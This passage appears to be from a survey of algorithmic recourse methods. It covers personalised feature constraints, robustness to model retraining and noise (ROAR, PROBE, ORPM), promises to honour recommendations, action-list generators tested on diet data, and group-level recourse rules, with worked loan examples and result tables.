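Questions about preference can fail to distinguish changes that are costly from changes that are impossible. A carer, for example, may be unable to work more hours. If a generator records this only as a strong dislike, it may still recommend longer hours when the alternatives look worse. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues therefore propose asking people which features they can't change before recommending anything, and then asking them to rank or score the rest by difficulty.

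They measured how such limits affect recourse on simulated loan data with four changeable features. For each person, they randomly selected which features could change. An exact solver, given the true causal equations, had to find approved profiles at least as common in the data as the person's original profile. A second method, iCARMA, is an amortised generator, which is trained once and then produces recommendations without a new optimisation each time. It treated plausibility as a goal instead of a requirement.

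| Features each person can change | Exact solver: valid | iCARMA: valid | iCARMA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

When only two features could be changed, the exact solver failed for nearly half of the people. iCARMA still found a recommendation for almost everyone, but about half of the profiles it recommended were less common than the person's own. This drop would not show up in results that report only validity.

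Average costs changed much less, rising from 0.057 to 0.077 for the exact solver as the number of changeable features fell from four to one. But that average covers only people who received a valid recommendation. It excludes anyone the limits left without recourse, so a stable average doesn't mean the limits were harmless.

Rankings had milder effects. When people could change all four features and only ranked them by difficulty, validity stayed the same. The rankings reduced the share of cases in which iCARMA recommended changing a person's least preferred feature from 85% to between 3% and 4%. But the recommended profiles became less plausible, and the few recommendations that still changed the least preferred feature would be useless to anyone who couldn't change it at all.

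Limits on what each person can change can also reveal differences between groups. In the simulated data, women already faced higher costs than men, and the gap widened when each person could change only two features. It widened further when high earners were more likely to be able to change their income and savings, and others the loan's amount and duration. Budde and colleagues then gave people an artificial race label that affected only which features they could change. The label alone created gaps in cost and plausibility, and non-white women fared worst.

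The researchers designed these profiles, so the gaps can't be used to estimate the size of real ones. But they do show that an auditor who assumes everyone can act on the same features can find equal recourse for two groups when one of them is much less able to follow the advice. Asking people for their individual limits won't remove that inequality, and some people will have no recourse unless the lender changes its model or someone else helps them.

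### The shortage of tests with real applicants

All the preferences in these experiments came from researchers or random draws. De Toni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that tests on real users were "still missing" from the recourse literature. They explained that a realistic test is difficult to arrange because it needs people who feel that a machine has made an unfair decision about their own lives. Two years later, Budde and colleagues still had no representative data on real preferences, and described some earlier work on personalisation as mainly qualitative research on interfaces and user experience.

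The studies that do involve people usually ask them to imagine a situation. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, recruited 54 people online to act as loan officers. Each read 15 cases and ranked three ways of explaining the decision to the customer. The first stated only the required profile, such as an income above $42,000. The second suggested a general kind of action, such as reducing debt, and the third named a specific one, such as paying off a car loan.

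Participants ranked the specific action first in about 50% of cases, the general one in 26% and the bare profile in 24%. Their choices varied by case and person, and in their comments they mentioned social factors and whether the action seemed feasible. Singh and colleagues concluded that nobody can decide in advance which kind of explanation a given person should get. But the participants were choosing what to tell a customer, and an applicant who has to pay off the car might rank the three differently.

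## Recommendations that survive a change of model: ROAR and its successors

Even when a generator uses an applicant's real costs, the cheapest plan stops exactly at the decision boundary, so a small change to the model can make it fail. If the bank changes the model's constant from −2 to −2.2 while the invented loan applicant is opening a savings account and earning 10 more, the new profile scores −0.2 and the bank rejects it. Earning another 4 would have prevented the rejection but raised the plan's cost from 1.5 to 1.9.

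*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, lists 35 methods that try to make recommendations more reliable. Eighteen guard against recommendations failing when the model is retrained. The others deal with equally accurate models that disagree, people who carry out the advice inexactly, and small differences in the starting profile that lead to very different advice.

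### ROAR: planning for the worst model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, the first generator designed to withstand retraining. It assumes that each update shifts the model's weights w by some unknown δ from a limited set Δ, and looks for the profile x″ that does best against the worst of these shifts:

minimise over x″: max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x″; w + δ), approval) + λ cost(x, x″)

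The loss is high when the shifted model rejects the profile or only narrowly approves it. Here λ multiplies the cost, so a smaller λ produces a larger safety margin. The search alternates between two steps:

1. Inner maximisation: hold the profile fixed and find the shift that makes its loss highest.
2. Outer minimisation: hold that shift fixed and move the profile one gradient step towards a lower total.

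Suppose we measure the applicant's income and debt in tens of thousands. The bank's weights are then 0.5 for income, −1 for debt and 0.5 for the account, with a constant of −2. If each of these four numbers can shift by 0.02, the worst model for the applicant's finished profile is

score = 0.48 × income − 1.02 × debt + 0.48 × savings − 2.02

With an income of 5, a debt of 1 and an account, the score is −0.16. Raising income to 5.33, or 53,300, brings the score back to 0 and the plan's cost to 1.83. The inner step has to be repeated because the worst model depends on the profile. For example, the account's weight makes no difference until the applicant opens an account.

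For a linear model, the worst shift lowers the score by the size of the shift times the sum of the profile's absolute values, here 0.02 × (5 + 1 + 1 + 1). In their main experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues rescaled numerical features so that each had an average of 0. People whose target profiles are far from average therefore need larger margins, even if they only have to make a small change.

For a neural network, ROAR first uses a tool called LIME to fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near the rejected person's profile. This approximation is most accurate close to that profile, but a safety margin moves the recommendation further away.

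### Corrected, later and distant data

To test ROAR, Upadhyay and colleagues trained one model on an original dataset and a second on a changed version, then checked whether recommendations made for the first model still worked on the second. For the German credit data, the changed version was a reissue that corrected coding errors. For a set of 2,102 small business loans in California, the first model used earlier records and the second used later ones. The third dataset covered 649 students at two Portuguese schools, and the researchers used one school's data to represent a change of location.

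The table shows the share of recommendations that still worked under the second logistic regression model, followed by their average L1 cost. At least 98% had worked under the first model.

| Change in the data | Gradient search | Integer programming | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 54%, cost 1.02 | 53%, cost 0.85 | 94%, cost 3.13 |
| Later loans | 31%, cost 3.57 | 16%, cost 1.50 | 98%, cost 3.14 |
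| Another school | 29%, cost 8.37 | 43%, cost 5.29 | 67%, cost 10.88 |

Integer programming finds the lowest-cost action for a linear model, but five in six of its recommendations failed on the later loans. ROAR's recommendations worked far more often, but their cost was two to nearly four times as high. Even under the original model, only 78% of ROAR's recommendations worked with a neural network and the corrected credit data, which suggests that the linear approximation was poor.

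Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost of ROAR's advice. At 95% confidence, one term alone in that limit is 1.22 times the largest distance between any two profiles, so the measured costs are a better guide to the costs people would face.

### PROBE: when the person misses the target

Even if the model stays the same, people rarely make exactly the recommended change. Someone advised to earn $500 more may get a raise of $505 or $499.95. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) defines the invalidation rate as the probability that the model rejects what the person actually achieves, when it would have approved the exact recommendation. The paper's method, PROBE, lets the person choose the highest invalidation rate they will accept.

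They represent the inexactness as random, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. For a linear score with weights w, a recommendation that reaches a score of s has the invalidation rate

rate = 1 − Φ(s / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A recommendation that stops at the boundary has s = 0 and fails half the time. Solving for s gives the margin needed for a target rate r:

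s = σ‖w‖ Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

Suppose the loan applicant can change only income and debt, and tends to miss the target for each by 0.3 units of effort (3 thousand of income or 1.2 thousand of debt). With weights of 0.5 and 0.4 per unit, ‖w‖ is 0.64.

| Accepted chance of failure | Score to aim for | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.56 |
| 35% | 0.07 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 2.06 |
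| 1% | 0.45 | 2.26 |

Cutting the risk from 50% to 10% costs 0.38, and cutting it from 10% to 1% costs almost as much again.

For other differentiable models, PROBE applies the formula to a linear approximation at the current profile and updates the approximation after each gradient step. It stops when the profile receives a favorable decision and the estimated rate is at most r. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a separate formula for trees.

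The experiments used PROBE with r at 35% and noise equal to a tenth of each feature's range. The table gives the average invalidation rate and L1 cost for logistic regression.

| Dataset | Gradient search | PROBE | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 46%, cost 0.62 | 34%, cost 1.56 | 0%, cost 3.56 |
| Reoffending | 47%, cost 0.22 | 28%, cost 0.63 | 0%, cost 2.99 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45%, cost 0.49 | 24%, cost 0.60 | 0%, cost 1.74 |

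PROBE recommended much smaller changes than ROAR largely because it accepted a much higher risk of failure. Few applicants would spend a year on a plan with a one-in-three chance of failure if a somewhat larger change would be safer. PROBE's advantage is clearer for neural networks, where it found working recommendations for at least 99% of people on all three datasets, while ROAR found them for 6% on Give Me Some Credit.

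The noise model probably overstates the risk for features that people can monitor. An applicant whose raise falls short by $100 can see this and put off reapplying. The noise model also adds noise to features that the advice doesn't change.

When the model is a neural network, a recommendation with a high score can still fail after the model changes. Jiang and colleagues describe work showing that the score also has to change slowly around the recommended profile. Some methods therefore check that neighbouring profiles score well too. Others use integer programming to verify that the recommendation still works under every shift of the network's weights up to a set size.

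### The lowest price of protection

Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, found that ROAR's search often misses lower-cost plans, so some of its high costs are avoidable. They score a plan by its loss plus λ times its cost, and give an algorithm that provably minimises the worst-case score when every weight can shift by up to α. The proof covers generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, which pass a weighted sum through a non-decreasing function.

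Their algorithm finds the worst model for the current profile, then changes whichever feature reduces the objective most. If that feature reaches zero, the worst-case shift in its weight changes direction, so the algorithm pauses there to update the worst model. It ran 10 to 100 times faster than ROAR.

Letting every weight shift at once is pessimistic, so *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) limits the combined size of the shifts. If their sum can't exceed α, the worst case is a shift of α in the weight of the feature with the largest absolute value. With d features there are only 2d such models, since each weight can go up or down. For each model, the algorithm finds the best plan among the profiles for which that model is the worst case. It then keeps the plan with the lowest objective value.

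For the loan applicant, a total shift of 0.02 would fall entirely on the income weight. An income of 52,100 would then be enough, and the plan would cost 1.71 instead of 1.83 because it guards against fewer changes to the model.

Kyaw and colleagues state their result for every L^p norm with finite p, but the argument works only for L1, the norm in their experiments. Suppose two features both equal 1 and the shift in the model's weights can have an L2 size of at most α. Moving one weight by α lowers the score by α, but moving both by about 0.71α stays within the limit and lowers the score by about 1.41α. The algorithm checks only 2d models, each with one weight moved, so it misses the worst one.

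When both methods had the same L1 limit, ROAR's price for logistic regression was 21% to 100% above the optimum on the German credit data. On the small business loans, it ranged from 63% above the optimum to 26 times the optimum. ROAR also changed more features than the other method, and all of them when λ was very small. Neither optimality proof applies to neural networks, because both algorithms then rely on a linear approximation.

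Recommendations designed for the worst-case model may not be the best ones for the model a bank adopts next. When Kyaw and colleagues tested recommendations on a model trained on later small business loans, their algorithm had the lowest costs at high levels of validity, but a version of ROAR did better at lower levels. Neither optimal algorithm enforces limits on what people can change. Adjusting the recommendations afterwards, for example so that age rises by no more than two years, made the highest levels of validity impossible to reach on the German data.

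### Using a forecast of the next model

A lender often knows which way its policy is heading. Kayastha and colleagues therefore let the generator use a forecast of the next model without relying on it completely. They minimise

β × R + (1 − β) × C

R is the gap between the plan's worst-case price and the lowest possible worst-case price. C is the gap between the plan's price under the forecast model and the lowest possible price under that model. The generator ignores the forecast when β is 1 and relies on it entirely when β is 0. The proof of optimality covers only these two values.

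If the bank expects to relax its constant to −1.9, the applicant needs to earn only 8 more after opening the account, at a cost of 1.3. If the constant then stays at −2, the applicant scores −0.1 and is rejected. A plan that works for any constant down to −2.2 has a cost of 1.9, even if the bank does relax its policy.

In experiments on one artificial and two real datasets, accepting a slightly higher worst-case price often made the plan much better under the forecast. When the generator fully trusted a wrong forecast, the price rose sharply with the size of the error. The researchers assume that someone supplies the forecast, and they made theirs by shifting the weights of known models. The experiments therefore show how useful a forecast is at different levels of accuracy, but not how accurately a lender could predict its next model.

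### Equally accurate models that disagree

A bank can train several models with similar accuracy that make different decisions about the same person. Suppose its second model ignores savings accounts:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1.75

Under this model, the applicant's lowest-cost plan is to earn 15 more, at a cost of 1.5. The lowest-cost plan under the original model also costs 1.5, but neither plan works under the other model. The applicant can satisfy both models at a cost of 2.0, either by earning 20 more or by earning 15 more and opening the account.

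*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) introduces ORPM, which looks for one plan that leads to approval from every model on a list, even if the models are of different types. The person sets a budget, and ORPM searches within it for the profile with the lowest worst-case loss.

1. Give all the models equal weight.
2. Find the affordable profile with the lowest weighted average loss.
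3. Increase the weight of the models with the highest losses on that profile, and repeat.

If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then after T rounds with n models the result is within

2 √(ln n / T) + average search error

of the best possible worst-case loss. This guarantee requires a limit on the error in step 2, which Jabbari can obtain for logistic regression and decision trees but not for neural networks. For trees, the formula covers a random choice among the profiles found, not any single one.

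The formula is also very conservative. For 24 models, its first term is still 0.25 after 200 rounds and would take about half a million rounds to reach 0.005. In practice, excluding the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the share of people with a plan that all the models classified favourably was the same after 200 rounds as after 1,000 in 132 of 135 set-ups.

With 24 logistic regression models of German credit and a budget of 2, an average of 92.5% of people per model had a plan within the budget. Only 64.4% had one for every model, even if the plan could differ between models, and 57.2% had a single plan that worked for all of them. ORPM found such a plan for 57.1%, so almost all its failures came from the models and the budget, not from the search. Raising the budget to 5 increased ORPM's success rate to 99.7%.

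Protection against the listed models may not extend to others. Jabbari tested the plans for linear models on 50 similar models that ORPM hadn't been given. The share of plans that every model approved fell only from 91.5% to 88.0% on data about Polish companies, but from 100% to 0% on Give Me Some Credit. ElliCE, which guards against a continuous range of linear models, still succeeded in 99% of cases on the same credit data.

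### The applicant pays, the bank decides

All these methods protect the applicant by asking for more effort, although the bank chooses when to retrain, which model to use and how far to move its threshold. The applicant also has to put in the effort for the margin in advance. If 100 people like the loan applicant follow the plan that takes 1.9 units of effort instead of the one that takes 1.5, they spend 40 extra units between them, even if the bank never changes its constant. *Setting the Right Expectations* points out that when a threshold falls, people who followed the advice have worked harder than they needed to.

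If the bank promised to honor its recommendations, applicants would follow the plan with a cost of 1.5, and the bank would bear the risk of a policy change. If it tightened its policy before they finished, it would have to lend to people who scored up to 0.2 below the new threshold. The bank can estimate that risk and spread it over many loans, whereas each applicant has only one application at stake.

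A margin makes more sense when the uncertainty comes from the applicant's own actions, as in PROBE, or when the advice comes from someone who can't commit the bank to a decision. Asking people how much risk they will accept is also fairer than choosing a margin for them, but a person with little time or money may have to choose the risky plan.

### Honouring the original advice

Wachter and her co-authors suggested in 2017 that a firm could agree by contract to approve anyone who met the stated terms in time. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020) that advice should be valid either indefinitely or until a stated date, so that people know a long plan will still count when they finish it. In their example, a student retakes courses to reach the grade average required for a computer science degree, but finds a year later that the requirement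 has risen.

They propose two rules, both borrowed from criminal law. Under the first, anyone who meets the terms before the deadline gets the benefit, even if the formula has changed for everyone else. Under the second, the milder of the old and new formulas applies. If the bank's constant moved to −2.2, the applicant would still qualify under the old formula, and if it moved to −1.9, earning 8 more would be enough under the new one. When neither formula is clearly milder, the applicant chooses. An adviser without power over the decision should at least warn the applicant that the formula may change.

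Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, object that a bank can't always keep such promises. In a sudden downturn, honouring them all could mean making many loans that the updated model predicts will fail. If every lender did this, the credit system could collapse. Borrowers may suffer too if they can't repay.

Ferrario and Loi suggest that a bank publish the conditions under which its promises lapse, such as a public economic index falling by more than a set amount. It could also promise to honour 90% of its recommendations in normal times, 70% in specified bad conditions and none in a crisis. Applicants could then plan for the risk. The index is the better safeguard, because an applicant can check whether it has fallen but can't tell whether the bank was fair in choosing which 10% of recommendations not to honour. Ferrario and Loi accept that this choice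 must follow a systematic rule that is public or open to independent audit.

They also propose adding every recommended profile to the next training set, labelled as approved, so that the new model is more likely to accept it. But that label reflects the bank's promise rather than evidence that the applicant repaid a loan. If many of the people who follow the advice would default, the model will learn to approve similar applicants, even those the bank made no promise to. Keeping a separate list of promises instead would avoid this.

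A deadline has to allow enough time for the recommended change. A year may be enough to get a raise, but *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that a master's degree takes several years and affects salary only after a further delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) deals with thresholds that rise because other applicants improve. It suggests setting the period from expert estimates or from how long earlier applicants took to reapply.

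A bank that makes no promise can still disclose the risk that a plan will fail. *Setting the Right Expectations* proposes telling people the chance that a plan will succeed if they complete it by a given date. A bank that keeps its past recommendations could estimate this chance from the share of them that its later models would have approved. Retraining on people who followed the advice can make that record misleading. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore sets a stricter test, in which the updated model must accept everyone whose completed plan the original model would have accepted, however many of those people are in the new training data.

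## Real-world actions and learned generators: the health and diet experiments of Naggita

A promise to honour a recommendation only helps people who know how to follow it. Naggita gives the example of a recommendation that someone cut their calcium intake from 309 to 113 milligrams. Nobody does that directly, because people eat foods, and each food changes their intake of many nutrients at once. The full recommendation sets targets for 19 nutrients, including twelve times as much fibre and almost no vitamin C.

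*Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces* (Naggita, Walter and Blum, 2025) proposes a remedy that also appears in Naggita's thesis. The generator chooses from a list of predefined actions, such as eating a certain food or completing a training programme. Each action has a known cost and effect on every feature. Someone has to compile this list first. Nutrition tables make that easy for foods, but banks have no equivalent table showing how an evening job affects a person's income and debt.

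### Choosing from a list of actions

Naggita's first program is for actions with numerical effects. It extends the feature-level integer program of Ustun and colleagues and also requires a linear classifier, with weights w and constant b. The list vⱼ holds the amount by which action j changes each feature.

minimise Σⱼ costⱼ aⱼ

subject to w · Σⱼ aⱼ (2εⱼ − 1) vⱼ ≥ −(w · x + b) + δ

aⱼ and εⱼ are each 0 or 1

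The choice variable aⱼ is 1 if the person takes action j. The sign variable εⱼ is 1 if the action's effects add to the person's features and 0 if they subtract from them, as when someone gives up a food. The small number δ puts the person just past the decision boundary.

Naggita calls this an integer linear program, but it isn't linear as written because the constraint multiplies aⱼ by εⱼ. Two new variables for each action make it linear. Let pⱼ be 1 if the person adds action j and mⱼ be 1 if they subtract it, with pⱼ + mⱼ ≤ 1. Then pⱼ − mⱼ replaces aⱼ(2εⱼ − 1) in the constraint, and pⱼ + mⱼ replaces aⱼ in the cost.

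The program also has a simpler form. Adding and subtracting an action cost the same, so the better direction is always the one that raises the score. Each action can therefore contribute |w · vⱼ| points:

minimise Σⱼ costⱼ aⱼ subject to Σⱼ |w · vⱼ| aⱼ ≥ points missing

The recommendation now depends only on how many points the person is missing, so everyone with the same score gets the same recommendation. Suppose the invented bank uses its original formula and lists three actions.

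| Action | Effects | Points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the car | Debt −6, income −4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Join the savings plan at work | Account opened, income +2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Take an evening job | Income +16, debt −2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The loan applicant is 1 point short, so the cheapest choice is to sell the car and join the savings plan, at a cost of 1.4. Someone with an income of 20, no debt and no savings account is also 1 point short and gets the same advice. But this person has no debt to pay off, so they would score −0.6 and be rejected again. The program needs limits on the resulting features, such as a minimum debt of zero, but Naggita's version has none.

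### Meeting every requirement at the lowest cost

The second program is for decisions that depend on a checklist. Here xᵢ is 1 if the person already meets requirement i, and dⱼᵢ is 1 if action j would meet it.

minimise Σⱼ costⱼ aⱼ

subject to xᵢ + Σⱼ dⱼᵢ aⱼ ≥ tᵢ for every requirement i

This is the weighted set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover every item on a list using sets with the lowest total weight. For example, if every threshold tᵢ is 1, a person in the state [0,0,0,0,1] meets only the last of five requirements.

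| Action | Requirements it meets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | [1,1,0,0,0] | 3 |
| B | [0,0,1,1,0] | 3 |
| C | [1,1,1,0,0] | 4 |
| D | [0,0,0,1,0] | 1.5 |

C and D meet the four missing requirements at the lowest cost, 5.5. A and B also meet them, at a cost of 6, as do B and C, at 7. A and D cost only 4.5 but leave the third requirement unmet.

This program distinguishes between people who miss the same number of requirements, because the best actions depend on which requirements they miss. Weighted set cover is NP-hard, so the search can become slow when the list of actions is long.

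### Two foods instead of nine nutrients

Naggita tested the numerical program on records of 9,120 people from a US health survey. A logistic regression model used 20 nutrients and three demographic features to predict whether each person had a healthy waist-to-hip ratio, with 85% accuracy. The actions were more than 3,000 foods, with costs in either dollars or calories. The table compares the numerical program's averages with those of the feature-level program.

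| | Feature-level program | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 9 | 2 |
| Features changed | 9 | 16 |
| People for whom each recommendation is optimal | 1.0 | 27.5 |
| "Improvement" | 4,484.5 | 12,765 |

The first row counts two different things. The feature-level program counts each nutrient as an action, although a person might need one food or a dozen to reach nine nutrient targets. Still, a shopper can act on the names of two foods without further calculation.

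The third row partly reflects how the programs work. Feature-level recommendations contain exact amounts, so even people with similar diets rarely get identical ones. The food program returns the same recommendation for everyone with the same score, whatever they eat. In a similar test on body mass index, someone who already consumed 6,163 milligrams of potassium a day was told to take cream of tartar, a baking ingredient rich in potassium.

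Naggita also argues that the food recommendations are fairer because their average cost varies less across groups defined by race, age and gender. The standard deviation of the group averages was 38% of the mean for foods and 80% for the feature-level program. But the food prices were the same for everyone, so this comparison can't show whether one group finds the foods harder to afford or obtain.

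### What "improvement" measures

Naggita defines improvement as the distance between a person's old and new features and prefers larger values, although this distance does not measure health. Most generators minimise the same distance.

For the person with 19 nutrient targets, the cheapest foods were cream of tartar and canned tuna, at $4.01. Their "improvement" was 16,683, compared with 5,680 for the feature-level recommendation. Almost all of the 16,683 comes from the 16,679 milligrams of potassium in the two foods. Measuring potassium in grams and keeping the other units the same reverses the ranking, because these distances become about 348 for the foods and 1,311 for the feature-level recommendation.

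The amount of potassium is also dangerous. Ng, Govindasamy and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperkalaemic cardiac arrest due to cream of tartar ingestion*, report that 100 grams of cream of tartar contains 16.5 grams of potassium, the amount in Naggita's list. The recommended daily intake of potassium is 2.8 to 3.8 grams. Their patient, a 70-year-old woman, took 166 grams of cream of tartar for constipation and had two cardiac arrests. Ng and colleagues calculate that nobody should take more than 23 grams of cream of tartar.

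Naggita warns readers not to use the recommendations for self-treatment. The warning is necessary because the model adds points for every extra milligram of potassium and the program sets no upper limit. The feature-level target of 6.5 grams was also too high, though far less extreme. The model was trained on what people reported eating, so its predictions can't establish that a change of diet would alter anyone's waist-to-hip ratio.

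### Actions that undo a stroke

For the set cover program, Naggita used records of 13,799 people from another US health survey, BRFSS. Each person had 16 yes-or-no features, such as low blood pressure and regular exercise, and had to meet the requirement for all 16. The 100 available actions were random lists in which each requirement had an even chance of being met, and they didn't correspond to anything a person could do.

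Some of the requirements are also impossible to meet. The US public health agency's documentation (CDC, 2023) defines a smoker as anyone who has smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life, and the stroke feature records whether a person has ever been told they had a stroke. No action can change either answer from yes to no. Yet one of Naggita's sample recommendations includes one action that removes a past stroke and another that removes a history of smoking. The BRFSS experiment can therefore test how well an algorithm solves or imitates set cover, but not whether its advice is useful.

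### Learning from solved cases

To avoid solving a new problem for every person, Naggita also trains neural networks on data that pairs each person with their optimal recommendation.

The learned generator has three versions. The first gives each action a probability of belonging to the recommendation. The second builds the actions as lists of zeros and ones. The third treats each complete recommendation as a category and picks one, so it can only recommend combinations that appeared in its training data.

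Naggita counts an answer as correct only if it matches the optimal recommendation exactly. The table shows accuracy on people who weren't in the training data. The first column of results includes everyone, and the others include only people whose optimal recommendation suits more than 10 or more than 40 people.

| Data | Everyone | More than 10 | More than 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index, with foods | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
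| BRFSS | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Simulated people, 20 features | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The 0.98 for BRFSS overstates what a new applicant can expect, because the filter removed people with unusual needs from the test data as well as the training data. Nobody knows in advance whether an applicant's optimal recommendation is a common one, so the relevant figure for an unselected person is 0.70.

The food data probably gave better results without a filter because the best foods depend only on the score, so the network has to learn only that score and the points at which the recommendation changes. For set cover, it has to learn the best response to each pattern of missing requirements, and the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of features. On simulated people, the version that picks a complete recommendation was right 97% of the time with 20 features, 74% with 50 and 35% with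 100.

A wrong answer can still flip the decision, but at a higher cost than necessary. With 100 features and only recommendations that suited more than 10 people, 37% of the answers were wrong, but 87% of those still flipped the decision, so about 5% of people got advice that would fail. Without the filter on recommendations, about 27% did. PAR's local search can repair failed proposals, but it needs access to the classifier, which Naggita's networks are meant to work without.

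Naggita reduced the errors by generating extra training examples for rare recommendations. Suppose someone in the state [0,1,0,0,1] chooses from actions A to D above. C and D are again the cheapest set that meets every missing requirement, although C also meets the second requirement, which this person already meets. If an otherwise identical person lacks the second requirement, the optimal recommendation must be the same, because C and D still work and an extra unmet requirement can't make a cheaper set sufficient. Adding such people to the training data raised accuracy with 100 features from 35% to 79%.

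### Who would supply the optimal recommendations?

Naggita suggests that training pairs could come from records of health interventions, or from school counsellors' successful advice on college applications. Such records show what worked but rarely whether something easier would have worked too. A network trained on them would therefore learn to repeat past advice, including any that demanded more of some groups than of others.

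In the experiments, the two programs produced the training pairs using the classifier, the complete list of actions and all the costs. The networks can work without this information only because it was used to prepare their training data. A bank that could prepare such data could also solve each applicant's problem directly, often in seconds with an exact solver. A trained network makes more sense for an outside adviser who receives solved cases from the bank but not its model. The adviser would need new cases whenever the bank changed the model.

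GenRe, the generator of Garg and colleagues, avoids the need for solved cases by learning from rejected people matched with accepted ones.

### Learning a policy by trial and error

Another way to avoid solved cases is to let the generator practise on the classifier. Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021), in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*, treat recourse as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results. It has four main parts:

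- The state is the person's current profile.
- An action changes a feature that the person can act on.
- The transition rule gives the possible next profiles. In one example, each step up in education has a 50% chance of also moving the person into the next age group.
- The reward is high for reaching an approved profile. Each action reduces it by its cost, and by a further penalty if the new profile is unlike those in the training data.

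FastAR learns a policy, a rule that gives the next action for any profile. After training, the same policy can be used for everyone. In the paper's loan example, a 25-year-old cleaner studies for a degree, with or without a part-time sales job. Depending on how long the degree takes and which jobs are available, the cleaner may become a clerk earning $60,000 at 28 or a technology worker earning $80,000 at 29. Unlike a fixed recommendation, a policy can adjust the advice when a step doesn't go as planned.

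Before approval, FastAR also gives a small reward equal to the predicted probability of approval, to guide the search. The reward for approval must outweigh the total of these smaller rewards. Suppose each later reward counts for 90% of the one before, and a person with a 40% probability of approval can stay there with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Each step then earns 0.3, and staying forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9), or 3. If approval were worth less than 3, the policy would learn to keep the person unapproved.

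FastAR, developed by Verma and colleagues, works with any type of classifier, but it needs many queries to the classifier during training and rules for how features affect one another. Without those rules, it lets any feature change independently. Because it learns its policy by trial and error, there is no proof that the path it finds is the cheapest.

### One rule for many people

A lender can also avoid running a separate optimisation for each applicant by giving the same advice to whole groups. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, which summarises recourse as a short list of rules. An outer condition defines a group, such as self-employed applicants, and inner rules list the changes its members should make. AReS selects rules that work for as many rejected people as possible, require small and easy changes, and are few and short enough to read.

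The bank lends to anyone who gets votes from two of its three trees, which check for an income of at least 50, a debt of at most 8, and a savings account. One rule might be: "If you owe more than 8 and have no account, reduce your debt to 8 and open an account."

| Income | Debt | Account | Result of the rule | Cost of the rule | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | No | Approved | 1.0 | 1.0 |
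| 55 | 10 | No | Approved | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 5 | No | Rule doesn't apply | – | 0.5 |

The rule is ideal for the loan applicant in the first row. The second applicant already has one vote, so following the rule means doing twice as much as necessary. The third gets no advice, although opening an account would be enough. In AReS, a rule can also apply to someone for whom it doesn't work, because the method balances errors against the number of people covered.

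To estimate how hard each feature is to change, Rawal and Lakkaraju ask experts to compare features in pairs. If βᵢ is the cost of changing feature i, the probability that an expert calls it harder to change than feature j is

exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

If three in four experts say that income is harder to change than savings, the two costs differ by log 3, or about 1.1. The resulting costs are the same for everyone.

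Counterfactual explanation trees, which Kanamori and colleagues introduced in 2022, divide people with a decision tree and assign one action to each branch. Everyone gets advice, and anyone can check which branch applies to them. In *GLANCE*, Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) note that these trees take too much computation for large problems, and propose two faster methods. The first sorts people into many small clusters and finds several actions for the average member of each. It then merges clusters whose members or actions are similar until the desired number remains, and keeps one action per cluster. The second builds a tree and lets the user choose which features divide the groups.

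An action that works for several people may not be optimal for any of them, so keeping only the most popular of everyone's optimal actions can miss it. Suppose two people at the three-tree bank already have savings accounts, so each needs one more vote. The first earns 40 and owes 10, and can get the vote by paying off 2 of debt, at a cost of 0.5. The second earns 49 and owes 30, and can get it by earning 1 more, at a cost of 0.1. Neither action works for the other person. The lowest-cost action that works for both is to pay off 2 of debt and earn 1 more, at a cost of 0.6, which is six times the cost of the second person's optimal action.

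The rules give auditors an overview they can use before a lender puts a model into service. If the rules tell most men to open an account and most women to raise their income, an auditor can see that pattern at once, but might miss it in thousands of individual recommendations. In a user study by Rawal and Lakkaraju, participants could detect bias and discrimination in recourse from such rules.

Kavouras and colleagues average costs only over people for whom an action works, so their summary figures need to be read carefully. In the example above, advising both people to earn 1 more has an average cost of 0.1 but leaves the first person rejected, while the action that helps both has an average cost of 0.6. People missing from the average may still have recourse through an action that didn't make the short list, but finding out requires a separate search for each of them.

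## Many applicants acting at once: recourse under competition

A rule that gives the same advice to a whole group works only if the lender can accept everyone who follows it. Most individual recommendations make the same assumption. The assumption holds if a bank lends to anyone above a fixed score, but not if it gives a set number of loans to the highest scorers.

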